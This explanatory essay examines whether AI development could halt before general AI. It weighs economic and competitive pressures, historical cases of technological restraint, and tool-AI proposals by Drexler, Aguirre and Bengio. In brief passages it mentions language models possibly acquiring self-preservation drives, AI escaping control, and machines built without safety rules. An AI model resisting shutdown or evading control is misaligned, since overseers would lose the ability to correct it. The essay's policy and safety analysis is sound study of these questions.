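# Whether AI development could stop short of general machine intelligence

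## What it would mean to stop short of general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that can do the range of intellectual work that people do, at least as well as people do it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other companies set out to build one. Some researchers and campaigners want development to stop earlier, at systems that are very useful but limited, and people have long argued over whether that could happen. Sceptics think each useful system brings in money and know-how for a more general one, so no firm or government will ever choose to stop. Their opponents answer that societies have restricted profitable technologies before, and that advanced AI depends on scarce chips, which inspectors can count. This argument is about whether a stop is feasible. Whether it would be good for the world is a separate question, but people's views on it affect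 feasibility, because they try harder to prevent things that frighten them.

### The terms

A narrow AI system does one task or works in one domain, and engineers have to rebuild much of it to use it for another. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an example.

General AI, or AGI, performs at or above human level across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones that are new to it. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) define it in similar words in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with the technology. They warn in a footnote that dividing AI into narrow and general is a simplification, and it looks like more of one now than it did then. The obvious candidate for general AI is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It is a language model, a program that learns to predict text and picks up many other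 skills in the process. People disagree about whether it qualifies as general AI.

A superintelligence would greatly exceed human performance in nearly all intellectual work, but nobody has built one. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser describes calculators as superhuman but narrow. A superintelligence would have the kind of lead over people in science and strategy that calculators have in arithmetic.

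AI systems also differ in who makes the decisions. Tool AI informs or assists people, who then decide and act themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention APACHE, an expert system that gives medical advice to doctors, who still choose the treatment. An agent takes many steps toward a goal without anyone approving each one. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 acts as an agent when a user hands it a whole project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, mentions a trial in which the business professor Ethan Mollick asked it to start a profitable business.

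Tool and agent are the ends of a scale, as Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human*, and one model can be at either end depending on the permissions its users give it. Aguirre, a physicist, wants governments to block AGI but still asks for very powerful tools. He can do both because he uses "AGI" only for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence.

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which consist mostly of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. In training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the network does well on its training tasks. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication). Aguirre gives about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP for the well-known models of early 2025. If everyone on Earth did one sum every five seconds, that many operations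 would take around a billion years. Running the finished model is called inference. It takes far less hardware, and anyone who has a copy of the weights can do it. Most proposed limits therefore apply to training, because a big training run uses thousands of costly, specialised chips that inspectors have some chance of finding, while they have much less chance of finding a copied file.

### Three questions inside one

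People who say that nobody can stop AI may mean different things. They may doubt that inspectors could enforce a limit. They may accept that inspectors could enforce one but doubt that enough governments and firms would want it. Or they may expect a limit to take effect and then fail after some years.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, think superintelligence could end in human extinction if it comes before anyone knows how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out their draft treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They believe this would be enough technically if it started today, but they write that the political will does not exist.

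It is unclear whether the treaty would last. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a training run of roughly 4 × 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ FLOP now. The treaty would therefore have to restrict research as well as hardware, and even then a government might withdraw for fear that someone else had a secret project.

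Evidence on one of these questions does little to answer the others. For example, a complete register of the world's AI chips would not make the Chinese government want a treaty, and finding a hidden data centre would be no easier if a poll favoured a ban. But the answers do affect each other, since a government that expects a ban to collapse within five years has little reason to sign it.

People also differ in what they want to enforce. Restraint is any deliberate decision not to build AI that one could build, or to postpone building it. Its strongest form is relinquishment, which means giving up a line of technology for good. Samuel Butler wanted that in the nineteenth century, when he called for "war to the death" against machines. A delay is a halt that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. Scher and colleagues propose a delay that might last decades, and they list what would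 have to happen before it could lift, including a years-long record of success in making AI systems do what people intend. Pacing is milder still and slows the growth of capabilities without halting it.

These differences matter when people argue from history. Sotala and Yampolskiy reject relinquishment as unworkable because they know of no case in which people permanently gave up a general, multi-use technology. They consider the writer Bill McKibben's example of Japan, which abandoned firearms in the 1600s, and reply that Japan later fought in the Second World War, so its abandonment of firearms was not permanent. This is a fair argument against relinquishment but not against delay, since a pause that held for generations would satisfy nearly everyone who now asks for one.

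### Where AI stands in December 2026

Progress is easiest to see in software. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert needs for it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. At the start of 2026, the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about twelve, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The error range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks left that were hard enough to tell strong models apart. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the result as a time horizon of about a working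 week, doubling every 3.6 months.

Mathematics tests are becoming too easy to measure further progress in AI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a demanding mathematics benchmark, which leaves the next model almost no room to improve. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. A stronger model that OpenAI had kept internal produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalize and verify it.

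AI has also begun to speed up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's investigation of this at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explains most of the gain. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then helps to build the next generation.

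Models also still fail at many tasks. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI tried leading models on jobs its own employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report an average of 65% for the two best in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The following month, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer versions of the earlier leaders, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

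Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society notes, and whether AGI has arrived depends mostly on how it is defined. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) criticize an "illusion of consensus", in which everyone assumes the word has a shared meaning because everyone uses it.

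Part of the trouble is that breadth and level of ability are separate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google emphasizes breadth, telling Musser that AGI came with the first models that could use language, because users could suddenly ask them for an open-ended set of things. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI long before it was a business, says a truly intelligent system would learn much better than people do from far less reading, whereas current models are trained on vast amounts of internet text.

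Definitions of general AI also differ in which humans they use for comparison. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult and scores two models that are now old, GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory as a particular weakness. Aguirre's "full" AGI has to match top experts at essentially every cognitive task, which no single human can do. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose placing each system on the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults, across ten mental faculties. But they concede that good tests hardly exist for several of these faculties, including learning and social cognition.

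Even on a single test, a system's score can depend heavily on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

I don't think the evidence settles which definition of AGI is right, but the pattern is fairly clear. The leading models match or beat most people on many tasks where a computer can check the answer, and fall short on work that depends on judgment. It is therefore too late to stop short of AGI in Agüera y Arcas's sense, but AI has not yet reached AGI in Aguirre's sense.

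### How the stopping point moved

Sotala and Yampolskiy finished their survey in 2014, when working AI was narrow and many researchers expected AGI in twenty to a hundred years. They used "relinquishment" to mean abandoning work that could lead to AGI. Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 set the limit above AGI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a call for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would lift only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. The one-sentence statement, in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, does not mention AGI. Scher and colleagues also want to prevent superintelligence, but they would halt development before any AGI that could automate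 AI research.

Some of this shift is only a change in vocabulary. Agüera y Arcas remarks that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence. Aguirre still draws his line at AGI, but his definition is much more demanding than what Sotala and Yampolskiy had in mind.

The rest of the shift is real, and it changes what stopping short would mean giving up. In 2014, stopping short of AGI meant forgoing something nobody had. A ban on superintelligence would let firms go on selling models that write software and prove theorems. This somewhat weakens the economic argument that automation rewards generality, because buyers already have a lot of it. There may be very little time to impose a ban, though. Superintelligence is a higher threshold than AGI, but it may well be closer now than AGI was in 2014. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if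 the speed-up at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The practical limit can also be much lower than the name of the target suggests. Scher and colleagues would cap new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of Aguirre's figure for GPT-4, a model from 2023. The cap is low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better methods keep raising what a given amount of compute can do. Their treaty would still let people use existing models.

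The main positions are that nobody will stop, that firms can build useful AI without building autonomous general AI, and that governments can halt development by treaty or at least slow it. Their proponents disagree about whether general systems outcompete narrow ones, whether brain research opens a second route to AGI, and whether rivals can rationally hold back. They also disagree about what past restraint on profitable technologies proves, whether anyone can define a limit and enforce it, and whether rising capabilities make firms and governments more willing to stop or less willing.

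## The case that nobody will stop

The argument that nobody will stop doesn't assume that firms or governments want general AI. It assumes only that they keep taking steps that pay, and that enough of those steps lead there. No single author gives the whole of it. Sotala and Yampolskiy supply most of the economics, although they wrote as people who feared AGI, and other writers add the rest. The premises are roughly these:

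1. Automating a task pays whenever a machine does it about as well as a person and costs less.
2. Engineers have to rebuild narrow AI for each new task, so a system that could learn new tasks by itself would be worth much more.
3. The tasks that narrow AI cannot do are the ones that need flexibility, and their share of total costs grows as it takes over the others.
4. Commercial work on narrow AI, together with research on the brain, supplies the methods for general AI.
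5. No firm or government can decide to stop on behalf of the others.
6. Nobody has given up a comparable technology for good.

If all six hold, somebody probably builds general AI sooner or later, even if most people would rather they didn't.

### Why generality pays more over time

Firms automate to save money, work faster and make fewer errors. A machine that does a job almost as well as a person can still be worth buying, because it may cost less than a salary. Governments want the savings too. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that in 2000 the US Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010, and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015.

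Narrow AI delivers these savings one task at a time. A firm with a hundred tasks to automate may have to pay for a hundred engineering projects, whereas a general system could learn all the tasks once its developer had paid to build it.

The reward for generality also grows as narrow AI succeeds. Suppose that making a product takes 100 tasks, each costing $1, and that automating a task cuts its cost to $0.10. Each automated task then saves $0.90, which is 0.9% of the original $100 total. Once 50 tasks are automated, the total is $55, and automating one more saves 1.6% of it. Once 90 are automated, the total is $19, and automating one more saves 4.7%.

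Now suppose that narrow AI can do only 90 of the tasks, and that the last ten need a general system.

| Tasks already automated | Total cost | Saving from one more task | Saving from the ten hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 50 | 55 | 1.6% | 16% |
| 90 | 19 | 4.7% | 47% |

At first, the ten hard tasks account for a tenth of the firm's costs, and the firm can accept paying people to do them. Once narrow AI has done all it can, they account for more than half, and a general system would cut the firm's costs almost in half. Sotala and Yampolskiy make this point when they write that the leftover tasks will make up a growing portion of the economy and so strengthen the incentive to develop AGI.

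In money, though, automating the ten hard tasks saves the same 9 on each unit of the product at every stage. The total saving grows only if people buy more of the product as it gets cheaper. If customers spend a million dollars a year on it whatever the price, and the price follows the cost, automating the hard tasks is worth $90,000 a year at the start and about $474,000 at the end. If they buy a fixed number of units, it is worth the same at the end as at the start. People probably do use more software as it gets cheaper, but the number of funerals doesn't rise when their price falls.

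The example fails if customers or laws reserve the last tasks for people. A law may require a doctor to sign a prescription or a judge to pass sentence, and audiences still pay to watch people play chess, although computers have been better at it for decades. If all ten remaining tasks are like this, the cost stops falling at 19, even with a general system. Firms would then have a strong reason to lobby against the laws, but lobbying wouldn't change what audiences want to watch. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that automating all or nearly all jobs will eventually make economic sense, which assumes that few tasks are reserved in this way. They may be right, but the cost figures alone aren't enough to establish it.

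A similar argument concerns autonomy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare giving a cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum or a robotic arm, with building a robot that cleans the room alone. However good the equipment is, each room still needs a person, while a manufacturer can build a thousand robots for a thousand rooms. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they think the same reasoning covers virtually every job. The essayist Gwern Branwen has also argued that agents will beat tools.

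Competition adds to the pressure, because whoever waits for a human decision in a market or a fight may lose to someone who doesn't. Sotala and Yampolskiy point to trading programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each trade, and to armed forces that want people to supervise robotic weapons rather than order each shot.

### Where the methods come from

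People may want general AI without knowing how to build it. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, explains why he came to think that ordinary commercial work could be enough to produce it. When he studied machine learning in 2007, he saw "just a bunch of hacks" that had little to do with real intelligence. After he learned some cognitive science, the brain also seemed to him to consist of separate algorithms, which could look as dumb up close as those in narrow AI. He concluded that narrow AI and brains differ in degree, and that people could build broad AI by combining a lot of narrow work in the right way.

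Tomasik expected partial general AI to arrive in pieces, with human labour and narrow programs filling the gaps until someone found better solutions. Many of the pieces would be useful products, so they would spread before anyone had finished the whole. If he was right, there may be no final leap for a government to forbid. He allowed a long time for this, giving about a 75% chance of human-level AI within 300 years, barring major disasters.

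He was partly wrong about how it would happen. Developers built today's leading models by training single large networks, mostly on text, that picked up many skills at once, rather than by joining many narrow programs together. But he was right that the intermediate stages would sell. Developers have turned each generation of language models into a product, without reaching an obvious place to stop.

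Tomasik took brain research as evidence that general intelligence has ordinary components. The research might also provide designs to copy, most literally through whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain. He mentions a speculation by Jeff Hawkins and Andrew Ng that the brain's cortex runs one basic learning algorithm, which would make copying easier. But he doubts that this covers everything the brain does, because structures such as the amygdala seem to have specialised functions. He would prefer governments to spend less on both AI and cognitive science. That would be hard to achieve, since much of the support for brain research comes from people who want to cure diseases and have no interest in building AI.

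Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had listed even more routes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993): computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. The number of routes made him more confident that one of them would work. He thought that linking people to computers might be much easier than AI, because humans already have the abilities that are hard to build into a machine. That guess looks poor now, because AI has advanced much faster than brain implants. The other routes would matter mainly if governments managed to block the one that companies are using.

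### A decision that nobody owns

Vinge used "singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over technical progress and the future becomes unpredictable. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation gives such an economic or military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also expected competition to favour machines without built-in safety rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable.

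Sotala and Yampolskiy explain why regulators would find this hard. One country's refusal might defeat a worldwide limit, and limits in one country could give another a reason to speed up. They cite the economist James Miller, who extends the problem to companies, arguing that the more developers there are, the more likely each is to take a risk because somebody else will take it anyway. Theorists have built formal models of such races.

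They also cite Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who doubted that governments would regulate AGI, because it has no clear boundary with narrow AI and its benefits are much more obvious than its risks. Goertzel and Pitt thought governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that showed everyone AGI was possible, as the Soviet satellite did for space travel. They feared that human-level AGI might then arrive before diplomats could finish a treaty.

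The size of today's training runs casts doubt on part of this reasoning. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the view that AGI would be much harder to detect than a nuclear weapons programme because it needs far less infrastructure. Their 2014 survey also included Branwen's observation that the most advanced chips come from a few very expensive factories, which are easy targets for regulation. Nobody can decide for everyone, but a handful of governments and companies control most of what a frontier project needs, and an agreement among them is easier to imagine than one among thousands of independent laboratories.

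### Joy and Kurzweil

The best-known debate about giving up a technology of this kind began in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired. He feared that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves and escape control. He considered shields against them and a retreat into space, rejected both, and concluded: "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment".

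Joy acknowledged that stopping would be hard, because companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. He also knew that projects can continue after the original reason for them is gone. The physicists at Los Alamos began work on the atomic bomb for fear that Hitler would get one, and they carried on after Germany had surrendered. But Joy also cited the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons as an example of restraint. It judged that others could easily copy whatever it invented and that it would be safer if the weapons did not exist. Joy thought inspectors could verify a similar decision about the new technologies, though this would mean some loss of privacy and trade secrecy.

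Ray Kurzweil (2000), an inventor known for his forecasts of accelerating progress, replied in *Promise and Peril* that nobody could carry out relinquishment on that scale. In a competitive world, he wrote, it would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He added that there was no central project to cancel. Nanotechnology, for example, came from a general trend toward smaller devices, which people pursued in countless projects for different reasons. He also argued that a ban would drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would do it.

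Kurzweil did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment, giving up a specific dangerous capability while keeping the rest of the field. His example was a guideline that nanotechnologists should not build devices that can replicate in the natural environment. He thought he and Joy disagreed about how broad a ban could be.

For AI, then, the question is whether anyone can separate a dangerous part from the useful rest. Kurzweil didn't find a way to do this in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He writes that there is no absolute protection against strong AI, by which he means roughly AGI, because an intelligent system could get around the barriers that might contain a simple replicator. He expected strong AI to emerge from many separate efforts and thought an open market would do most to give it human values. Later writers have suggested places to draw the line, such as Aguirre's definition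 of AGI or the compute limit in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues.

Even Kurzweil thought "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums" might sometimes be necessary, like the one biologists observed for ten months in the 1970s while they worked out rules for gene-splicing.

### Is the future already written?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the most general version of the argument, which he called the technological completion conjecture. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes it as the claim that people will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease". The EA Forum's earlier wording covered only "important basic capabilities".

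The conjecture is compatible with a permanent ban on AGI if a permanent halt in one field counts as efforts ceasing, which is unclear. Otherwise, it implies that no such ban would last. Either way, it doesn't specify when inventions will arrive or in what order. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that Bostrom himself has recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. That advice would be useless if people couldn't influence the order.

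Barnett and colleagues go further than Bostrom. They compare civilisation to a stream that people can obstruct but not redirect as it runs down into a valley, and they expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Their main evidence is that people keep inventing the same things independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on different sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each built a jet engine in the 1930s. AI seems to follow the pattern too, since by their estimate enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

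This is good evidence that inventions rarely depend on one inventor. It is much weaker evidence about whether people can prevent an invention, because nobody was trying to prevent the telephone or cheap aluminium. Barnett and colleagues also cite attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press and failed to contain Protestantism, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery and smugglers took the designs abroad, and American restrictions on encryption collapsed in the 1990s. But in all three cases the technology already existed and the authorities were trying to stop it from spreading, which is usually harder than preventing its development, especially when development is expensive.

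They accept human cloning as a counterexample, the one clear case on their list of a technology that people could have developed and didn't. But they answer that cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage and that it became feasible only about a generation ago. They explain the decline of nuclear power in the United States by noting that coal and gas do the same job. Sotala and Yampolskiy make a similar point about the pesticide DDT and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, which Western countries abandoned when they had reasonable alternatives. Both groups doubt that anything could replace advanced AI in this way.

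The Mechanize essay's remaining claim is narrower than its title suggests: attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, although it may be possible to delay or regulate its use. This is plausible, but it is compatible with much of what people who want to slow AI are asking for.

In *Technocalvinism* (2025), Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, rejects the determinism outright. He takes its message to be that if you can't beat them, you might as well join them. He thinks people can speed up some technologies relative to others, much as Bostrom proposed.

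### Two objections

Some critics think talk of inevitability mainly serves the companies that build AI. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry, companies promise that AGI is close so that investors keep paying for chips and data centres. The belief that "if one company doesn't achieve it, another will" also gives governments an excuse to do nothing. For example, the Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". Fortune reported that Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor when he announced the company.

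But a claim can be both convenient and true, and some of the people who described these pressures had no such product to sell. Vinge thought the result might be human extinction, Sotala and Yampolskiy were looking for ways to prevent a catastrophe, and Joy wanted the work to stop.

This reply doesn't answer the stronger objection that the belief that nobody can stop AI can be self-fulfilling. If officials believe it, they won't try, and the lack of serious attempts then looks like proof that they were right. Anyone who cites the last few years as evidence of inevitability has to show that governments tried to stop development and failed, because we learn little about what would happen if they tried from the fact that they didn't.

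The AI Now Institute was less convincing when it called AI models shallow and cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have since begun to do a great deal of expert work in mathematics and software, so doubts about the technology are a poor reason to expect it to stall.

Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, argued by contrast that commerce would leave general AI short of investment. In *The End of Science?*, a chapter of his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he wrote that companies prefer to profit from methods they already have because nobody can predict which new idea will pay off. As proof, he cited how little was being spent on paths to general AI compared with applications such as game-playing programs. He also called deep learning, the training of large neural networks,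 a dead end for general intelligence.

If he had been right, the premise that automation rewards generality would have been seriously weakened, because firms might have wanted a general system and still never paid for the research. Nearly the opposite happened. By 2025, AGI had become central to how AI companies appealed to investors, as the AI Now Institute complains. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. The money went into deep learning, which produced the most general systems anyone has built. Companies could pursue profit and generality together because the product they were selling was a general model.

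Larson could reply that something is still missing, since today's models do worse on work that depends on judgment. He had argued that no one knew how to program abduction, the reasoning that picks out a plausible explanation from countless possible ones. But his technical examples are now out of date. In a favourable review of the book, Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence*, the mathematician William Dembski writes that people easily understand sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two things, while machines do no better than chance. Current language models handle such sentences without trouble.

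Dembski also points out that Larson never called AGI impossible. Larson claimed that nobody had grounds to call it inevitable, and that claim doesn't depend on his forecast about funding.

### From a strong incentive to a certain outcome

Having an incentive to build general AI doesn't guarantee success. In the 1980s the Reagan administration had military reasons to want advanced AI and feared that Japan would get it first. It spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which, according to the AI Now Institute, failed to meet its own goals. Lack of technical progress is a much less likely obstacle now, but the argument also omits the reasons not to build general AI. A government that expected AGI to escape its control would have a strong incentive to prevent it, including in its own country. The United States gave up biological weapons for a similar reason, despite their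 military uses.

It also matters whether a stop would fail soon or only eventually. If governments agree to stop and their agreement has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it has an even chance of lasting between six and seven years. If the yearly chance is 2%, it has an even chance of lasting about 34 years, but less than a 2% chance of lasting 200. The claim that general AI will come eventually is almost certainly right in both cases, but a 34-year stop would cover most of a working life.

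The premises about profit and rivalry are reasons to expect a high rate of collapse, but the rate also depends on how frightened the parties are and how easily they can catch each other cheating.

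## The case for useful AI without autonomous general AI

A stop short of general AI would be more likely to last if it required less sacrifice. Several researchers have tried to design a replacement for advanced AI, though sceptics doubt that anything could replace it as other products replaced DDT and CFCs. These researchers think people could have most of what they want from AI without building systems that are general, highly capable and free to act by themselves. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) hope that such a replacement would also help governments agree on limits, since they would give up less by signing. The designs differ in what they leave out: the all-purpose agent, a combination of three properties, or the pursuit of goals.

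### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) points out that customers want a translation, a spacecraft design or a safe drive home, and that a different system can supply each one. He calls each of these a service, and a collection that covers every task "comprehensive AI services".

Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal of history, psychology and chemistry, but its job would still be to turn one text into another and then stop. He argues that training it harder for that job would narrow its behaviour, because any computation it spent on something else would be waste.

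Existing AI services would help develop new ones. If a hospital wanted a program to schedule its operating theatres, one service would interpret the request, others would propose designs, write the program and look for faults, and people would guide the work. The hospital would get a finished product that stays the same until developers release a new version. Developers would improve it by pooling data from every hospital that used it, much as Tesla pools data from its cars, so no copy would have to rewrite itself. Rival services could also check each other's work.

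Drexler sees little commercial value in an all-purpose agent because he thinks a collection of services could do whatever the agent could, including develop new abilities, with less risk. He accepts that the speed of markets and battles may force people to hand over tactical control to AI. He expects much weaker pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because people have more time to make them and can evaluate advice before following it.

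To keep development on this path, he relies not on a law but on guidelines for developers and on ordinary engineering practice, which already builds complicated software out of separate parts. His proposal would stop short of one kind of system without limiting capabilities. He expects services to reach a superintelligent level and to automate AI research along the way.

### Any two of three properties

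Aguirre wants a limit on AI development, based on the three properties in his definition of AGI: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system can have some of these properties without the others. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold outperforms human experts, but only at one task. GPT-4 was general, but it did little without supervision and didn't match experts.

The rules get stricter the more of the properties a system is strong in. A system strong in one property might need a safety case before release, depending on its use. A safety case is a documented argument that the risk of serious harm is below a set level. The developer of a system strong in two would have to register it before training, and later produce a safety case and pass independent audits. If a system were to be strong in all three, a government would have to approve the developer's safety plan before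 training. The safety case would have to guarantee a limit on the risk, and the system would need an off switch that nobody could remove.

Aguirre's summary is that nobody should build such systems until someone can guarantee that they are secure. A developer could therefore get permission for AGI in principle, but would need guarantees that nobody knows how to give today. The outright ban is on computation above set limits, 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system, and only an international agreement could lift it. Governments may find these limits hard to maintain as chips and methods improve.

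Regulators take years to set up, so Aguirre would begin with liability. Someone who sues an AI developer now usually has to show that the developer was at fault. Under his proposal, if the system had all three properties, the developer and the other companies involved in making it would have to pay for any harm it did, regardless of fault. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could avoid the stricter rule by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe. Aguirre hopes that companies would then choose safer designs without waiting for a regulator.

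Aguirre expects to keep almost all the benefits of AI without building AGI. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4. A developer could also spend half of a fixed budget on general training and half on one field, producing a system with superhuman ability in that field and near-human general understanding. Aguirre admits that some cures would arrive later and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks that if AGI has benefits that tools can't provide, nearly everyone can still enjoy them after a wait, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. This depends on how long the wait is, and someone with a fatal disease would have good reason to oppose a long one.

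Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar distinction. In a 2024 essay about the race to AGI, he defined tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals, and he argued that it could do almost everything people are excited about. He wants governments to set safety standards that companies must meet before they release a system, as drug companies must before they sell a medicine. A company that couldn't show it could control its AGI would not be allowed to release it. Tegmark has also worked on mathematical proofs that an AI system has some property, such as always letting people shut it down. Aguirre would use such proofs too, but he wrote in 2025 that they worked only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

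### A predictor with no goals

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build a system called Scientist AI that explains and predicts but has no preference about what happens. He and others are developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit. Bengio and colleagues, drawing partly on Tegmark, argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to give probabilities.

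The proposed system has two parts. One generates theories that explain the data. The other estimates how likely an answer is to be true by combining the plausible theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. If two equally good theories put the risk that a drug causes liver damage at 0% and 20%, the system reports 10%. An ordinary neural network might settle on one of the theories and report 0%.

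Scientists could use such a system without letting it act. It would suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between the leading theories, and people would run them and add the results to its data. Bengio and colleagues expect this to make research much faster, especially in medicine. They also want to use Scientist AI to check the actions other AI systems propose, and eventually to help design a safer superintelligence. Like Drexler, they aren't asking people to give up highly intelligent AI.

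An AI system might acquire unintended goals during training. Language models, for example, may pick up human drives such as self-preservation from the text they imitate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two precautions. The training data would record most sentences as claims that somebody made, and the system would have to estimate separately whether each claim is true. Training would also use a fixed set of data and never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

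They then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible predictors are grouped by training score, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a predictor that helped to cause a catastrophe would have to give many wrong answers that fitted together, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards that pattern.

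The proof's value depends on those two expectations, and nobody can measure either one yet because nobody has built the full system. The step that labels the data, for example, exists only as a list of requirements. The proof also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent built around the predictor.

| Proposal | May be built | May not be built | What holds the line | Benefits expected |
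|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Services for any task, at any level of ability | Self-modifying all-purpose agents, which he discourages but would not outlaw | Design practice and guidelines | Everything general AI could provide |
| Aguirre | Systems strong in one or two properties, with audits for two | Systems strong in all three without safety guarantees; anything above the compute caps | Compute caps, liability, licensing | Almost everything, some of it later |
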